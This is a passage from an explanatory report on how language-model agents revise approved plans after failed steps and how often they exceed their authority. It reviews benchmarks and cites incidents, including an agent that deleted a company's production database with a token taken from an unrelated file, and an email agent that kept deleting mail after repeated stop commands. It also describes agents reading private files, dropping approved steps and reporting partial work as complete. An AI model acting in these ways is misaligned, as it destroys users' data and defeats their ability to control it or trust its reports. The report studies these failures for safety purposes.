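| AI medical devices | The maker, using criteria the FDA has authorised | Listed modifications, methods and pass marks | The law on these plans has no emergency exception | Internal records and updated labelling; notice of malfunctions if the FDA requires it |
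| Perseverance, as planned in 2020 | Scheduling software, within set constraints | The activities and constraints in the input plan | Separate software makes the rover safe | Ground tools reconstruct what ran |

### Where software agents differ

Investigators who propose a change can usually keep following the old protocol while the board considers it, and most pilots can stay on their cleared route while they wait for an answer on the radio. An agent whose step has failed often has to stop, because the approved way of continuing no longer works. The consequences depend on when it stops. Pausing before the database move begins may delay the work by an hour, while pausing halfway through switching users could leave some of them on each server.

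Agents also make far more changes, and make them much faster. A review board can discuss each amendment to a study at a meeting, but an agent can easily revise its approach dozens of times in an afternoon, too often for a person to review each revision. Approving whole classes of change in advance suits agents better in this respect, but only for changes specific enough to test.

The biggest difference may be in the incentives to call a change minor. Investigators have such an incentive because they want their studies to continue, so the rules give the decision to a board that can suspend a study if they ignore its requirements. A pilot who misjudges an emergency is aboard the aircraft and can lose their licence. An agent trained to finish tasks may favour whichever label lets it continue, and it faces neither the danger nor a comparable penalty. It can also write a persuasive justification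 for almost any label in seconds.

For the same reason, copying an emergency exception is risky. An agent could mistake a missed deadline for an emergency, although nobody is in danger. The research and aviation exceptions are acceptable largely because they cover actions that reduce an immediate danger. In the database move, the nearest equivalent would be sending users back to the old server if the new one started corrupting orders. Uploading the backup to an outside account because the maintenance window was about to close would not qualify, however urgent the agent considered it.

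## How do language-model agents revise their plans, and do they keep to them?

A language-model agent can depart from an approved plan without an explicit decision to do so, whereas investigators and pilots usually know when they are departing from one. The agent's plan is normally just text in the model's input, alongside error messages, file contents and the model's earlier reasoning, and the model generates the next action from all of it. Whether the plan restricts the agent depends mostly on the program around the model.

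### Where the revision happens

The simplest design is ReAct, a loop in which the model writes a line of reasoning, takes one action, reads the result and starts again. It has no written plan. If the backup disk is full, the model reads the error message and chooses another action, such as clearing space or trying another machine, but the record doesn't mark this as a change of plan.

Many agents add a plan to the same loop. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) call this version Plan+ReAct. The model first writes a plan, and the program includes it in the prompt for every later step but never checks the actions against it. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) point out that several widely used programming agents work this way, so their plans are only advice. If the agent moving the database had this design, the engineer's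 approval would only add the plan's four lines to the prompt.

In a planner–executor–replanner loop, a planner writes the steps, an executor carries out the current one, and the planner then rewrites the remaining steps if the result requires it. Each revision produces a new list that someone could compare with the old one, and the program could pause at that point to ask a person for approval.

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, built a version of this loop for agents that use websites. After the agent has worked on a subgoal, a language model judges whether the page shows the intended result. If several attempts fail, the agent decides whether the old plan can be repaired. If it can, the agent writes new subgoals from the current page onwards. Otherwise it discards the plan and writes another. The model chooses between repair and replanning, whereas IPyHOPPER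 always tries the task just above the failed action first.

In an orchestrator–worker design, one agent divides the task into subgoals, assigns them to other agents and combines the results. The workers may have their own plans. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent in which a manager writes a high-level plan and delegates parts of it to a search agent. The search agent plans its part, then takes up to four steps before updating its list of facts and revising its plan. It can repeat this cycle until it has an answer. The manager's plan can stay unchanged while the search agent's plan changes every few actions. If the engineer's four steps were the manager's plan, a worker would deal with the full disk and might report to the manager only that the backup had succeeded.

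Oota and colleagues also tested two designs at opposite extremes. One writes a complete plan and follows it without replanning. The other, which they call search, writes several plans, carries out each one separately and keeps the run that a judge rates best. Search suits simulations, where a failed attempt does no harm. On the company's real servers, it would carry out several database moves when the engineer had approved at most one.

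### Editing only the part that looks wrong

The closest relative of HTN repair among these designs is Plan-and-Patch, which Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-and-Patch*, introduced as a way to change part of a plan and leave the rest alone. Its plans consist of nested subgoals, each with a sentence stating its intent. At the bottom are executable steps, each with an action, its arguments and the result that the planner expects. A repair works as follows:

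1. The executor carries out the steps in order until the task succeeds or the run fails.
2. After a failure, the executor compares the plan with the record of what happened. It selects the smallest set of steps inconsistent with the results and explains what is wrong, or reports that it cannot find a faulty step.
3. The program blanks out the selected text.
4. The planner fills the gap, using the explanation and the text on both sides. Everything outside the gap stays exactly as it was.

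The planner is a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing words anywhere in a text, while most language models write from left to right. Kumar and colleagues compared it with a left-to-right model of the same size. Without special training, the diffusion model filled gaps in travel and meeting plans correctly 53.7% of the time, against 27.0% for the left-to-right model. Nearly all of the advantage came from travel plans. After both models were trained on household tasks and a crafting game, they repaired plans about equally well.

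In one household example, an agent has to find two bars of soap and put them in a cabinet. The patch changes one search location from the countertop to the toilet and leaves the other seven steps unchanged. But the selected region also includes the plan's reasoning and three statements of intent. The smallest faulty region can therefore include the kind of high-level text that a reviewer reads, such as "back up the database". Protecting an approved plan would require a further rule that patches must not change certain lines.

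Repairs also often changed steps that the agent had already completed. In the household tasks, only 38% to 40% of repairs to plans with at least one completed step left all the completed steps unchanged. In the crafting game, 55% did so with the diffusion model and 74% with the ordinary one. This did no harm in the tests, because every repaired plan ran again from the original starting state. The database agent cannot return to its starting state, so if a repair changed a completed step, the plan would no longer match what the agent had done.

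Choosing what to repair is hard too. On 175 failed plans, the diffusion model's repairs succeeded 29.1% of the time when a judge with access to a working plan chose the region to repair, and 17.1% when the executor had to choose from the record alone. For the ordinary model, the figures were 29.7% and 21.1%.

Many of these plans may not have needed repair. When Kumar and colleagues gave the same household plans to a stronger executor, Claude Sonnet 5, success rose from about 45% to about 95%. Either the plans were mostly sound and the small executor carried them out badly, or the stronger one made up for mistakes in the plans. A failed step is therefore weak evidence that the plan is wrong, and an agent that responds by rewriting the plan may replace a part that would have worked on a second try.

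### What happens when retries run out

An agent can also keep the plan fixed and retry the failed step. *RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for carrying out plans written in plain language. The system first lists constraints that any correct solution must satisfy, then checks the result of each step against the relevant ones. If a result fails, the system retries the step with an explanation of the error. In a test on calendar scheduling, this checking raised accuracy from 75.4% to 81.1%.

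After a set number of failures, however, RunAgent asks a fallback model to do the step and moves on "without further verifications or checks" so that the rest of the plan can run. The fallback's answer goes into the same record as the answers that passed verification, so later steps build on it.

An unchecked step could do more harm in the database move, where the constraints would include keeping customer data on company machines, than in a scheduling puzzle, where the worst outcome is a wrong schedule. RunAgent could reject several attempts that broke this constraint, then let the fallback model make the same attempt unchecked. Even the earlier checks would come too late, because RunAgent examines a step's output after carrying out the step, and by then the data would have left the company. After repeated failures, MarkovSim consults the engineer instead.

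RunAgent also addresses partly completed steps, a less obvious departure from a plan. Srivastava and colleagues observed that when an instruction applies to every item in a list, language models usually carry it out for only some of them. Their plan language therefore has a keyword, FORALL, that makes the program create a separate sub-step for each item. Without something similar, an agent told to copy forty tables might copy thirty and report the step as done.

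### Do agents carry out the plans they declare?

Oota and colleagues measured how often Plan+ReAct agents followed their own plans. They tested three models on benchmarks of simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena), and bug fixing in real software (SWE-bench Verified). A rule-based program matched each step of the declared plan to the agent's actions. A run passed only if the agent carried out every step the program could score, in the declared order, though it could take other actions between steps.

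The table gives the lowest and highest pass rates among the three models, for all plans and by number of steps.

| Benchmark | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 21.5–27.4% | 53.3–91.7% | 36.5–49.6% | 4.8–21.4% | 0–1.2% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28.2–44.6% | 62.4–73.3% | 24.8–39.2% | 13.4–31.2% | 8.6–12.7% | 4.2–11.3% |
| SWE-bench | 12.1–25.4% | 33.3–47.9% | 13.3–25.6% | 4.1–15.5% | 5.6–21.2% | 0–3.6% |
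| WebArena | 42.2–67.9% | 65.9–84.5% | 59.1–68.7% | 39.7–64.1% | 18.4–52.3% | 5.4–32.5% |

Agents complete longer plans in order less often, partly because one missed step fails the whole run. An agent that follows each step 90% of the time would complete a four-step plan in order 66% of the time, but a ten-step plan only 35% of the time. For two of the three models on ALFWorld, the rate fell much more steeply with length than this would predict. Some length groups contain very few plans, especially on ALFWorld, so small differences between cells mean little.

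A run also fails if the agent runs out of time, even if it was following the plan until then. It is often unclear whether an agent has carried out a step. On 100 ALFWorld runs, Oota and colleagues compared the program's verdicts with those of two people, using a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.31 and 0.34 between the program and each person, and only 0.35 between the two people.

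The models were Qwen3.6-35B, Gemma-4-26B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which are small or mid-sized. The best models of late 2026 would probably do better, but finishing more tasks doesn't necessarily mean that they follow plans perfectly.

### What enforcing the structure achieves

In the other designs that Oota and colleagues tested, the program rather than the model starts each step, so the steps always start in the right order. But the program can still run out of time before finishing the plan. On ALFWorld, the orchestrator–worker design's plans averaged 10 to 13 steps. It completed 79% to 85% of the steps, but finished the entire plan in only 30% to 41% of tasks.

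Enforcement often improved results, but not always. The table gives the share of tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed under each design.

| Design | ALFWorld | SWE-bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no plan | 44.0% | 38.4% | 45.5% |
| Plan+ReAct | 48.0% | 36.0% | 47.2% |
| Fixed plan, no replanning | 55.6% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Planner–executor–replanner | 63.3% | 39.5% | 38.9% |
| Orchestrator–worker | 84.0% | 44.2% | 53.7% |
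| Search | 91.8% | 40.0% | 58.0% |

Adding a plan to ReAct made little difference on any of the three. On WebArena, the agent did worse with a fixed plan than with one it could ignore, which suggests that some departures from the plan were useful. Search has an unfair advantage because it tries several plans for each task.

Another language model rated the written ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, but its ratings were a poor guide to success, with a correlation never above 0.18. DeepSeek's Plan+ReAct plans scored an average of 2.84 but succeeded only 48% of the time, while its search plans scored 2.53 and succeeded 91% of the time. A human reviewer might judge plans better than this model did, but a plan that reads well may still fail in execution, and the agent will then have to change it.

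### When the plan conflicts with the agent's habits

Oota and colleagues let each agent write its own plan. Liu and colleagues gave agents a plan and then varied it, which is closer to what happens when a person edits a proposal. Their standard plan for fixing a software bug has four phases: navigate the code to find the relevant part, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers compared eight settings:

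- the standard plan;
- no plan;
- the plan without the reproduction phase;
- the plan without the validation phase;
- the plan with runs of the project's existing tests added at the start and end;
- the plan with a final summary added;
- the plan with patching moved before reproduction;
- the standard plan repeated to the agent every five steps.

They tested four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) in 21,120 runs. All four are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

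The study scores compliance by combining three fractions:

```
coverage   = planned phases that occur / all planned phases
order      = most phases that first occur in the planned order
             / all planned phases
fidelity   = planned phases
             / (planned phases + other kinds of phase that occur)
compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)
```

Software labels the phase of each action, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two people (0.99 on a scale like the one above). Phases are much easier to recognise than specific steps because the categories are broad. For example, any new test that the agent writes or runs after the patch counts as validation, however little it tests.

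A single score can also hide which phase is missing. Suppose the database agent backs up the data, copies it and switches users over without checking the copy. Coverage and order are both 3/4 and fidelity is 1, so compliance is 0.83. An agent that carries out all four steps in order but adds three kinds of harmless extra work also scores 0.83.

The models had habits that the plan did not fully override. With no plan at all, they still followed much of the standard workflow, presumably because of their training. When the researchers removed the reproduction phase, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced the bug less often but did not stop. When the plan put patching before reproduction, Devstral-small usually reproduced the bug first anyway. So a reviewer who deletes a step or changes the order cannot assume that the agent will comply. (The edited plans only left out a phase and did not forbid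 it, so an explicit prohibition might work better.)

Every model solved fewer problems without the standard plan, and a plan with a missing phase could be worse than no plan. But each model also solved between 11 and 34 problems only when it had no plan, although much of this was chance. In the cases the researchers examined, the standard plan led the model to write a faulty test, which it spent the rest of the run trying to pass. Without the plan, the model skipped the test and fixed the bug. The answer may also have been in its training data.

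GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the report already made the cause clear, and followed the plan more closely on harder problems. Liu and colleagues conclude that strict compliance with a plan is neither necessary nor always beneficial. But an agent working from an approved plan may not have been free to take a shortcut, even if it worked.

Repeating the plan every five steps was the most successful change. It improved compliance for DeepSeek-V3, left it about the same for the others, and helped all four models solve more problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan loses influence as errors, file contents and earlier reasoning accumulate in the prompt. Repeated attempts at a failed step add more of this material, so an agent may be most likely to lose track of the plan when it has to decide on a repair. Reminders are easy to add, but an agent can ignore them as it did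 the original plan.

On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, compliance was 13% lower on average. That comparison used only 31 problems because the models solved so few.

### Replanning can work better and match people less

Aghzal and colleagues studied how plans change when agents revise them. They gave agents 104 tasks on live websites, each with a reference plan based on steps that human experts had marked as essential. The agents wrote their own plans, either in ordinary text or in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal language for specifying the conditions and effects of each step. After a failure, an agent could replan once.

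Replanning increased both the share of subgoals that the agents completed and the share of tasks that succeeded. The new plans drew on what the agents had learned about each website. But they also matched the human plans less closely, as these figures for GPT-5 nano show:

| | Text, before | Text, after | PDDL, before | PDDL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps with a full match | 60.6% | 56.1% | 67.7% | 59.0% |
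| Human steps split into smaller ones | 29.5% | 33.8% | 22.7% | 19.6% |
| Human steps only partly covered | 5.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| Human steps missing | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| Agent steps with no human counterpart | 29.4% | 35.0% | 15.4% | 15.4% |

The fall in full matches reflects different changes in the text plans and the PDDL plans. In the text plans, the agent mostly split human steps into smaller ones, which is refinement and would rarely bother a reviewer. It also added more steps of its own. In the PDDL plans, about one human step in seven was missing after replanning, compared with one in 45 before. A missing step is more worrying, though it may have been unnecessary on that website.

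The agents never saw the human plans, and nobody had approved any plan. The study therefore measures how far a revised plan is from one a person might write, whereas a real reviewer would compare it with the plan they had read. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a higher success rate as a sign that the revision stayed close to what people had in mind.

Even when GPT-5 nano received the better, human plans, it completed only 38.5% of them. About a third of its actions had no effect on the page, and 16.7% took it outside the website that the task required. When stuck, agents often searched the web and sometimes found the information on a different site. The subgoal would then look complete, but a user who had asked for a particular shop's opening hours might not trust another site's answer.

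### Which plan should count?

When an agent changes its plan, anyone measuring its adherence has to choose between the old version and the new one. Oota and colleagues compare Plan+ReAct runs with the first plan the agent declared, so a sensible change of approach can count as a failure. The Agent GPA (goal, plan, action) framework has the opposite problem.

Jia and colleagues designed this framework to find out why agents fail. It uses several language-model judges, each looking for a different kind of fault. One judge scores plan adherence from 0 to 3. It is instructed to find the initial plan and every later revision, then check the actions that follow each revision against the revised plan. To earn the top score after a necessary replan, an agent must follow the revised plan exactly.

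Suppose the backup disk is full, and the agent replaces step 1 with "rely on last night's backup". It explains that the disk has no room, then follows the new plan exactly. Its adherence score could be 3 out of 3, even though it has dropped a step that the engineer approved. The score also resets with each revision. The search agent described earlier revises its plan after at most four tool calls, so it could follow every version exactly and still end up far from its original plan.

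A separate judge rates the quality of the plan, including whether the agent had a good reason to change it and whether the new plan solves the problem. It is meant to catch faults like one in a research task, where the first two steps failed and the agent produced an "updated" plan identical to the original. But a revision can be logical, necessary and efficient and still be unacceptable to the engineer, and neither judge checks whether anyone approved it.

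The adherence judge is fairly reliable. On test runs, it found 89% of the adherence errors that people had identified, and its agreement with human scores was 0.77, where 1 is perfect. The plan-quality judge, which could flag a bad revision, did worse. It found 71% of the few relevant errors, and its agreement with human scores was 0.50.

A score of 100% can be ambiguous for the same reason. In experiments by Oota and colleagues, the planner–executor–replanner design completed every planned step on ALFWorld, but its plans were only about four steps long, and it could rewrite any step it had not yet reached. A fuller evaluation would report both how well the agent followed its latest plan and how much that plan differed from the one a person approved.

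None of these studies recorded what a reviewer would have accepted, so their figures do not measure silent replacement. Many of the departures they count are harmless, and some passing runs could contain changes a reviewer would refuse. The table applies two of the scoring rules to the database move, assuming that the agent writes down a reason for each revision and then follows the revised plan.

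| What the agent does | All four original steps, in order | Adherence to the latest plan | Would the engineer object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backs up to a second company disk, then does steps 2–4 | Pass | Can score 3 | Probably not |
| Copies the data while someone clears the disk, then backs up, checks and switches | Fail | Can score 3 | Probably not |
| Relies on last night's backup, then does steps 2–4 | Fail | Can score 3 | Probably |
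| Backs up to an outside account, then does steps 2–4 | Pass | Can score 3 | Yes |

The outside account passes both tests because neither looks at the engineer's two limits.

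## Do agents exceed their authority when something blocks them?

An agent can carry out every approved step and still exceed its authority, for example by backing up the database to an outside account. An agent that skips the step of checking the backup has departed from the plan, but it may not have accessed anything off limits.

Agents have exceeded their authority in real incidents and in about a fifth of the runs in one large benchmark. It is less clear how much blocked steps contribute, because the main experiments mix obstacles with other kinds of pressure.

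### Ability and permission

In most software, what users are able to do is nearly the same as what they are allowed to do. An administrator decides which files an account may delete, and the system blocks everything else. A language-model agent's tools and passwords determine what it is able to do, but its permission comes from a person's instructions, usually in ordinary language. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* that being able to delete the files in its workspace does not give an agent permission to delete them.

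This idea comes from the law of agency, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf. A person who exceeds the authority they were given has done wrong even if no harm follows. For example, suppose a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to delete, and the agent deletes a few promotions itself. The user has lost nothing of value, but the agent has made a decision that the user had kept for themselves.

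### From a failed login to a deleted database

In one case, an agent responded to a failed step with a workaround that nobody had approved. On April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an AI agent deleted the customer database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that its credentials did not match.

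The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, and did not know that it also allowed volume deletions. A single nine-second request destroyed the live customer data and the backups that Railway kept on the same volume. Crane had to restore a three-month-old backup. Railway later helped recover the data and changed its system to delay deletions, according to TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'*.

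The token made the deletion possible, but Crane had never asked the agent to delete anything. The agent had arguably already exceeded its authority when it took a token created for another purpose.

*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent ignored an instruction not to run destructive commands unless someone asked for them. As the agent later quoted it, the rule referred to commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. The agent made the deletion through a request to Railway, not git, so the rule, read literally, would not have covered it, although its purpose clearly did.

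When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model generates such explanations afterwards and they may not reflect what led to the action. Even if the guess had been right and no customer had lost anything, the agent would still have had no permission to delete the volume.

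### Measuring overstepping

Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench to measure how often agents exceed their authority. They started from 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorised, and turned each into a task that an agent can carry out in a simulated environment. They then used language models to create 242 variations, for a total of 286 tasks.

Each task has an "authorization contract" with three parts: an instruction, a list of completion criteria, and a list of actions that the user did not authorise. A contract for step 1 of the database move might look like this:

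```
Instruction:          Back up the customer database before the move.
Completion criteria:  A backup exists and can be restored.
Unauthorised actions: Send customer data outside the company.
                      Change anything on the old server.
```

A run completes the task if it meets at least one of the completion criteria, and oversteps if it includes at least one of the unauthorised actions. These are separate judgements, so a run can do both. In one task, for example, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum. The agent posts some of the user's sensitive code on the forum from their account, then reports the correct fix.

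The simulated environment lets the agent take unauthorised actions, but there is always a permitted way to finish. The agent sees the instruction but not the list of unauthorised actions, and the designers removed anything that would reveal the list. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether agents can infer unstated limits. An agent given the engineer's two limits in writing might do better.

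Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. They ran each model at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and run its loop of actions. In total, they did 6,864 runs across 24 configurations.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Running GPT-5.6 Sol in Anthropic's harness at the same effort raised its rate to 17.8%.

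More reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But two of the models changed in opposite directions. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%.

Agents exceeded their authority about as often in runs that completed the task (19.1%) as in runs that did not (19.7%). This does not rule out that obstacles lead agents to overstep, because an agent that gets around an obstacle by overstepping usually counts as having completed the task.

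Repeating a task gives an agent more chances to overstep. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, and the agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of the task-configuration pairs. These were fresh runs, not retries after a failure, but a system that retries a failed step also gives the agent several chances to choose an unauthorised method.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user can expect an agent to overstep in one of every five delegated tasks. Their benchmark doesn't justify that estimate for everyday use, because every task in it contains some pressure to overstep, and most everyday tasks probably contain less. The benchmark may also undercount overstepping, because it counts only the unauthorised actions on its list. Its automated judge was fairly reliable, agreeing with a person on 97 of 100 runs about whether the agent had overstepped.

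### Obstacles and other pressures

Zhang and colleagues classify the pressures in their tasks into 14 "situational triggers". Five come from the user's own instructions or settings, such as a vague request or two goals that conflict. The other nine come from the agent's surroundings, such as a colleague without authority who makes an unapproved action sound reasonable. Two of these nine resemble a failed or blocked step:

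- **Inconvenient compliant handling:** the permitted route works but takes more steps than an unauthorised shortcut.
- **Changed technical environment:** a tool, file location or default setting no longer works as the documentation or the agent's habits suggest.

In the database move, an inconvenient but permitted route might be a second company disk that the agent can use only after filling in a request form, while an outside account would work immediately. A changed environment might be a backup command that now writes to a different place.

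The paper gives no separate rate for either trigger, so the overall figure of 19.2% is not an estimate of how often agents overstep after a failed step. Every task also leaves a permitted way to finish, so none covers a complete block, such as a full backup disk when no other company machine has room. The agent's only acceptable choices would be to ask or to stop. A complete block might make overstepping more tempting, but it might also make the agent more likely to report the problem.

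One run the researchers describe is close to a case of a blocked step. A user asked an agent that used Gemini 3.8 Flash to find this quarter's target figure in its workspace. The agent listed the programs running on the machine, searched folders outside the workspace and read a private finance file. It ran out of steps without completing the task.

In 87 pairs of benchmark tasks that differed mainly in the type of pressure, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under deliberate attack. The attacks used the two malicious triggers among the benchmark's 14: a hidden command to take an unauthorised action, and a forged document, such as a fake approval, that makes the action look authorised. All four models overstepped less often under attack, although the difference for GLM 5.3 could have been chance. One possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is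 that developers train models to recognise injected commands, whereas an ordinary shortcut does not look suspicious.

Agents also were not clearly less likely to overstep when doing so would cause harm. In each of 91 pairs of tasks, the unauthorised action caused direct harm, such as a privacy breach or lost data, in one version but not in the other. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs with the harmful version and 20.8% with the harmless one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An agent might be nearly as likely to delete a company's only old backups as to delete worthless temporary files.

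### Does asking the user help?

The agents in AuthorizationBench could message a simulated user at any time, and did so before completing the task in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped their authority 14.0% of the time in those runs, compared with 21.6% in the rest.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the odds of overstepping (runs with an overstep divided by runs without one) in runs with a question were 0.60 times those in runs without one, after adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. The 95% confidence interval was 0.48 to 0.75, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The difference varied a lot between models. Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort overstepped in 2.6% of runs with a question and 21.4% of runs without one, while Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort overstepped in 15.3% and 16.8%, respectively.

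This association does not prove that asking prevents overstepping, because the agents chose when to ask. They may have asked more often in tasks where the limits were easier to notice, and they might have respected those limits even without asking. The adjustment accounts for a task's general subject, such as finance or travel, but not for how obvious its limits were.

In 313 runs, the agent both overstepped its authority and asked the user a question. In 214 of these (68.4%), it asked only after it had first overstepped, too late to prevent it. In the other 99, it asked at least one question before it first overstepped.

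Moving those 214 runs into the group that did not ask in time would give a biased comparison, because an agent that oversteps with its second action has had almost no chance to ask first. Asking would then look far more effective, with agents overstepping in about 5% of the runs in which they asked early enough and 25% of the others.

The simulated user also refused every unauthorised action that an agent proposed, even when it was bundled with acceptable ones. Real people may be less reliable, because they are busy, tired of answering questions, or influenced by how the agent describes a request. A better test would give the same agents the same tasks and require them to ask before certain actions in a random half of the runs. Even if asking helps, an agent that doesn't identify a workaround as a problem has no reason to ask about it. This is an argument for having an external system decide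 when a task needs new authorisation, as Soto proposes.

### Overreach when nothing has failed

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, studied agents that go beyond their authority simply because doing so seems useful. They define an agent's authority as a boundary *B* = (*D*, *T*, *S*, *H*), which has four parts:

- ***D*, data:** the information that the agent may read. In the database move, reading payroll files while looking for free space would go beyond it.
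- ***T*, tools:** the tools that the agent may use. Using an outside upload service would go beyond this part.
- ***S*, scope:** the task that the user requested. This would not include reorganising another team's files along the way.
- ***H*, time:** how long the agent may keep working. The agent should not go on copying customer data after the switch is complete.

"Authorization drift" occurs when at least one action crosses this boundary and no attacker caused it.

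Their benchmark has 648 tasks. Each can be completed using only permitted actions, with some effort, but also offers several tempting actions that exceed the agent's authority. The temptation is usually a piece of information, not an instruction, in the result of a permitted action. For example, an agent has to summarise a financial report for the marketing team, and the report mentions a board meeting about next quarter's marketing budget. One model reads the confidential minutes and emails the budget plans to the team, while another completes the task using only the report.

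Cao and colleagues tested 13 models. The table shows results for six of them in a simple harness.

| Model | Completed the task | Drifted | Completed it without drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
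| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Models that completed more tasks also tended to drift more, with a correlation of 0.86 across all 13 models (1 is the maximum). As a result, Ministral-3-14B, which is much smaller than the best models of its time, completed the most tasks without drifting. Llama-4-Maverick hardly ever drifted but completed few tasks.

AuthorizationBench showed no such correlation between completing tasks and overstepping. The results may differ because the studies tested different models. All four models in AuthorizationBench were fairly capable, but Cao and colleagues included some that could barely do the tasks and so had fewer chances to drift. The stronger models in their study are also older than those in AuthorizationBench.

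The drift was usually avoidable. Cao and colleagues examined 644 of the tasks across eight models, with up to 32 runs per task. In 86.2% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without drifting. In 8.4%, no run succeeded, and in the remaining 5.4%, every successful run drifted. But a separate human check of 20 tasks found faults in the permitted route of six.

These rates are a poor guide to how often agents drift in everyday use. To build the benchmark, Cao and colleagues had two models attempt each task eight times in total. They accepted a task automatically only if at least two attempts drifted, and people reviewed the tasks that never met that standard. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was one of the two models, which may help explain why it had the highest drift rate in the final results.

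Reading too much data was the most common type of drift in nearly every model, and it tended to happen early or midway through a run. Going beyond the requested task or continuing for too long usually happened in the second half. In the database move, an approval check just before the switch could stop some of the later drift, but by then the agent might already have read files it had no reason to open.

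Cao and colleagues also tried a planner–executor design. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's drift rate fell from 61% to 8%, but the share of runs it completed without drifting also fell, from 37% to about 21%. The model therefore drifted less largely because it got less done. The drift rate of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, rose from 12% to 21%.

Most of the temptations in this benchmark come after a successful action, so a system that checks for unauthorised changes only after failures would miss much of this behaviour.

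### The inbox that lost its instruction

An agent can also exceed its authority because it has lost the instruction that limited it. This seems to have happened in February 2026 to an OpenClaw agent used by Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment and safety at Meta. OpenClaw is an AI agent that can manage a person's email and calendar. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had tested it for weeks on a "toy" inbox. She then asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to.

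OpenClaw started deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot that Yue posted of the conversation. The agent ran a command to delete everything older than February 15 that was not on a list of emails to keep. At 6:00 p.m., Yue asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it to stop again in capital letters. The agent carried on and wrote itself a note to keep going until it had cleared everything old. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut down its processes.

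Accounts differ on how much the agent deleted. Windows Central reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes a researcher who said that Yue lost the entire inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent attempted to delete emails.

Yue's explanation was that the real inbox was large enough to trigger "compaction". A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of a long session gets close to that limit, the program replaces older parts with a shorter summary. Yue said the agent lost her original instruction during this process. It apparently kept the request to tidy the inbox but lost the condition that she had to approve any changes.

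This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Yue had also deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and said she might have missed one. Compaction doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop, since those messages were new. Perhaps the program did not pass her messages to the model while the model was still working.

Afterwards, the agent apologised and said it had saved a permanent rule to show its plan and get explicit approval before acting. A saved rule may last longer than a message in a conversation, but the model still has to read and follow it.

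Each retry of a failed step brings compaction closer. If the engineer's two limits appear only in the first message of the database move, a summary written after twenty failed backup attempts might keep the four steps but omit the limits. A short rehearsal with a small test database would probably not reveal this problem, just as Yue's toy inbox did not.

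## How can software hold an agent to an approved plan when a step fails?

Summer Yue told her agent to wait for approval, but that instruction was only text in the model's input, and it seems to have been lost when the agent's software shortened the conversation. A program outside the model can enforce a plan more reliably by refusing any action the plan does not allow, regardless of what is in the model's input. But when a step fails, the approved plan no longer works as written, so the program must either allow some way of changing it or give up.

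### What binds an agent after the user accepts a plan

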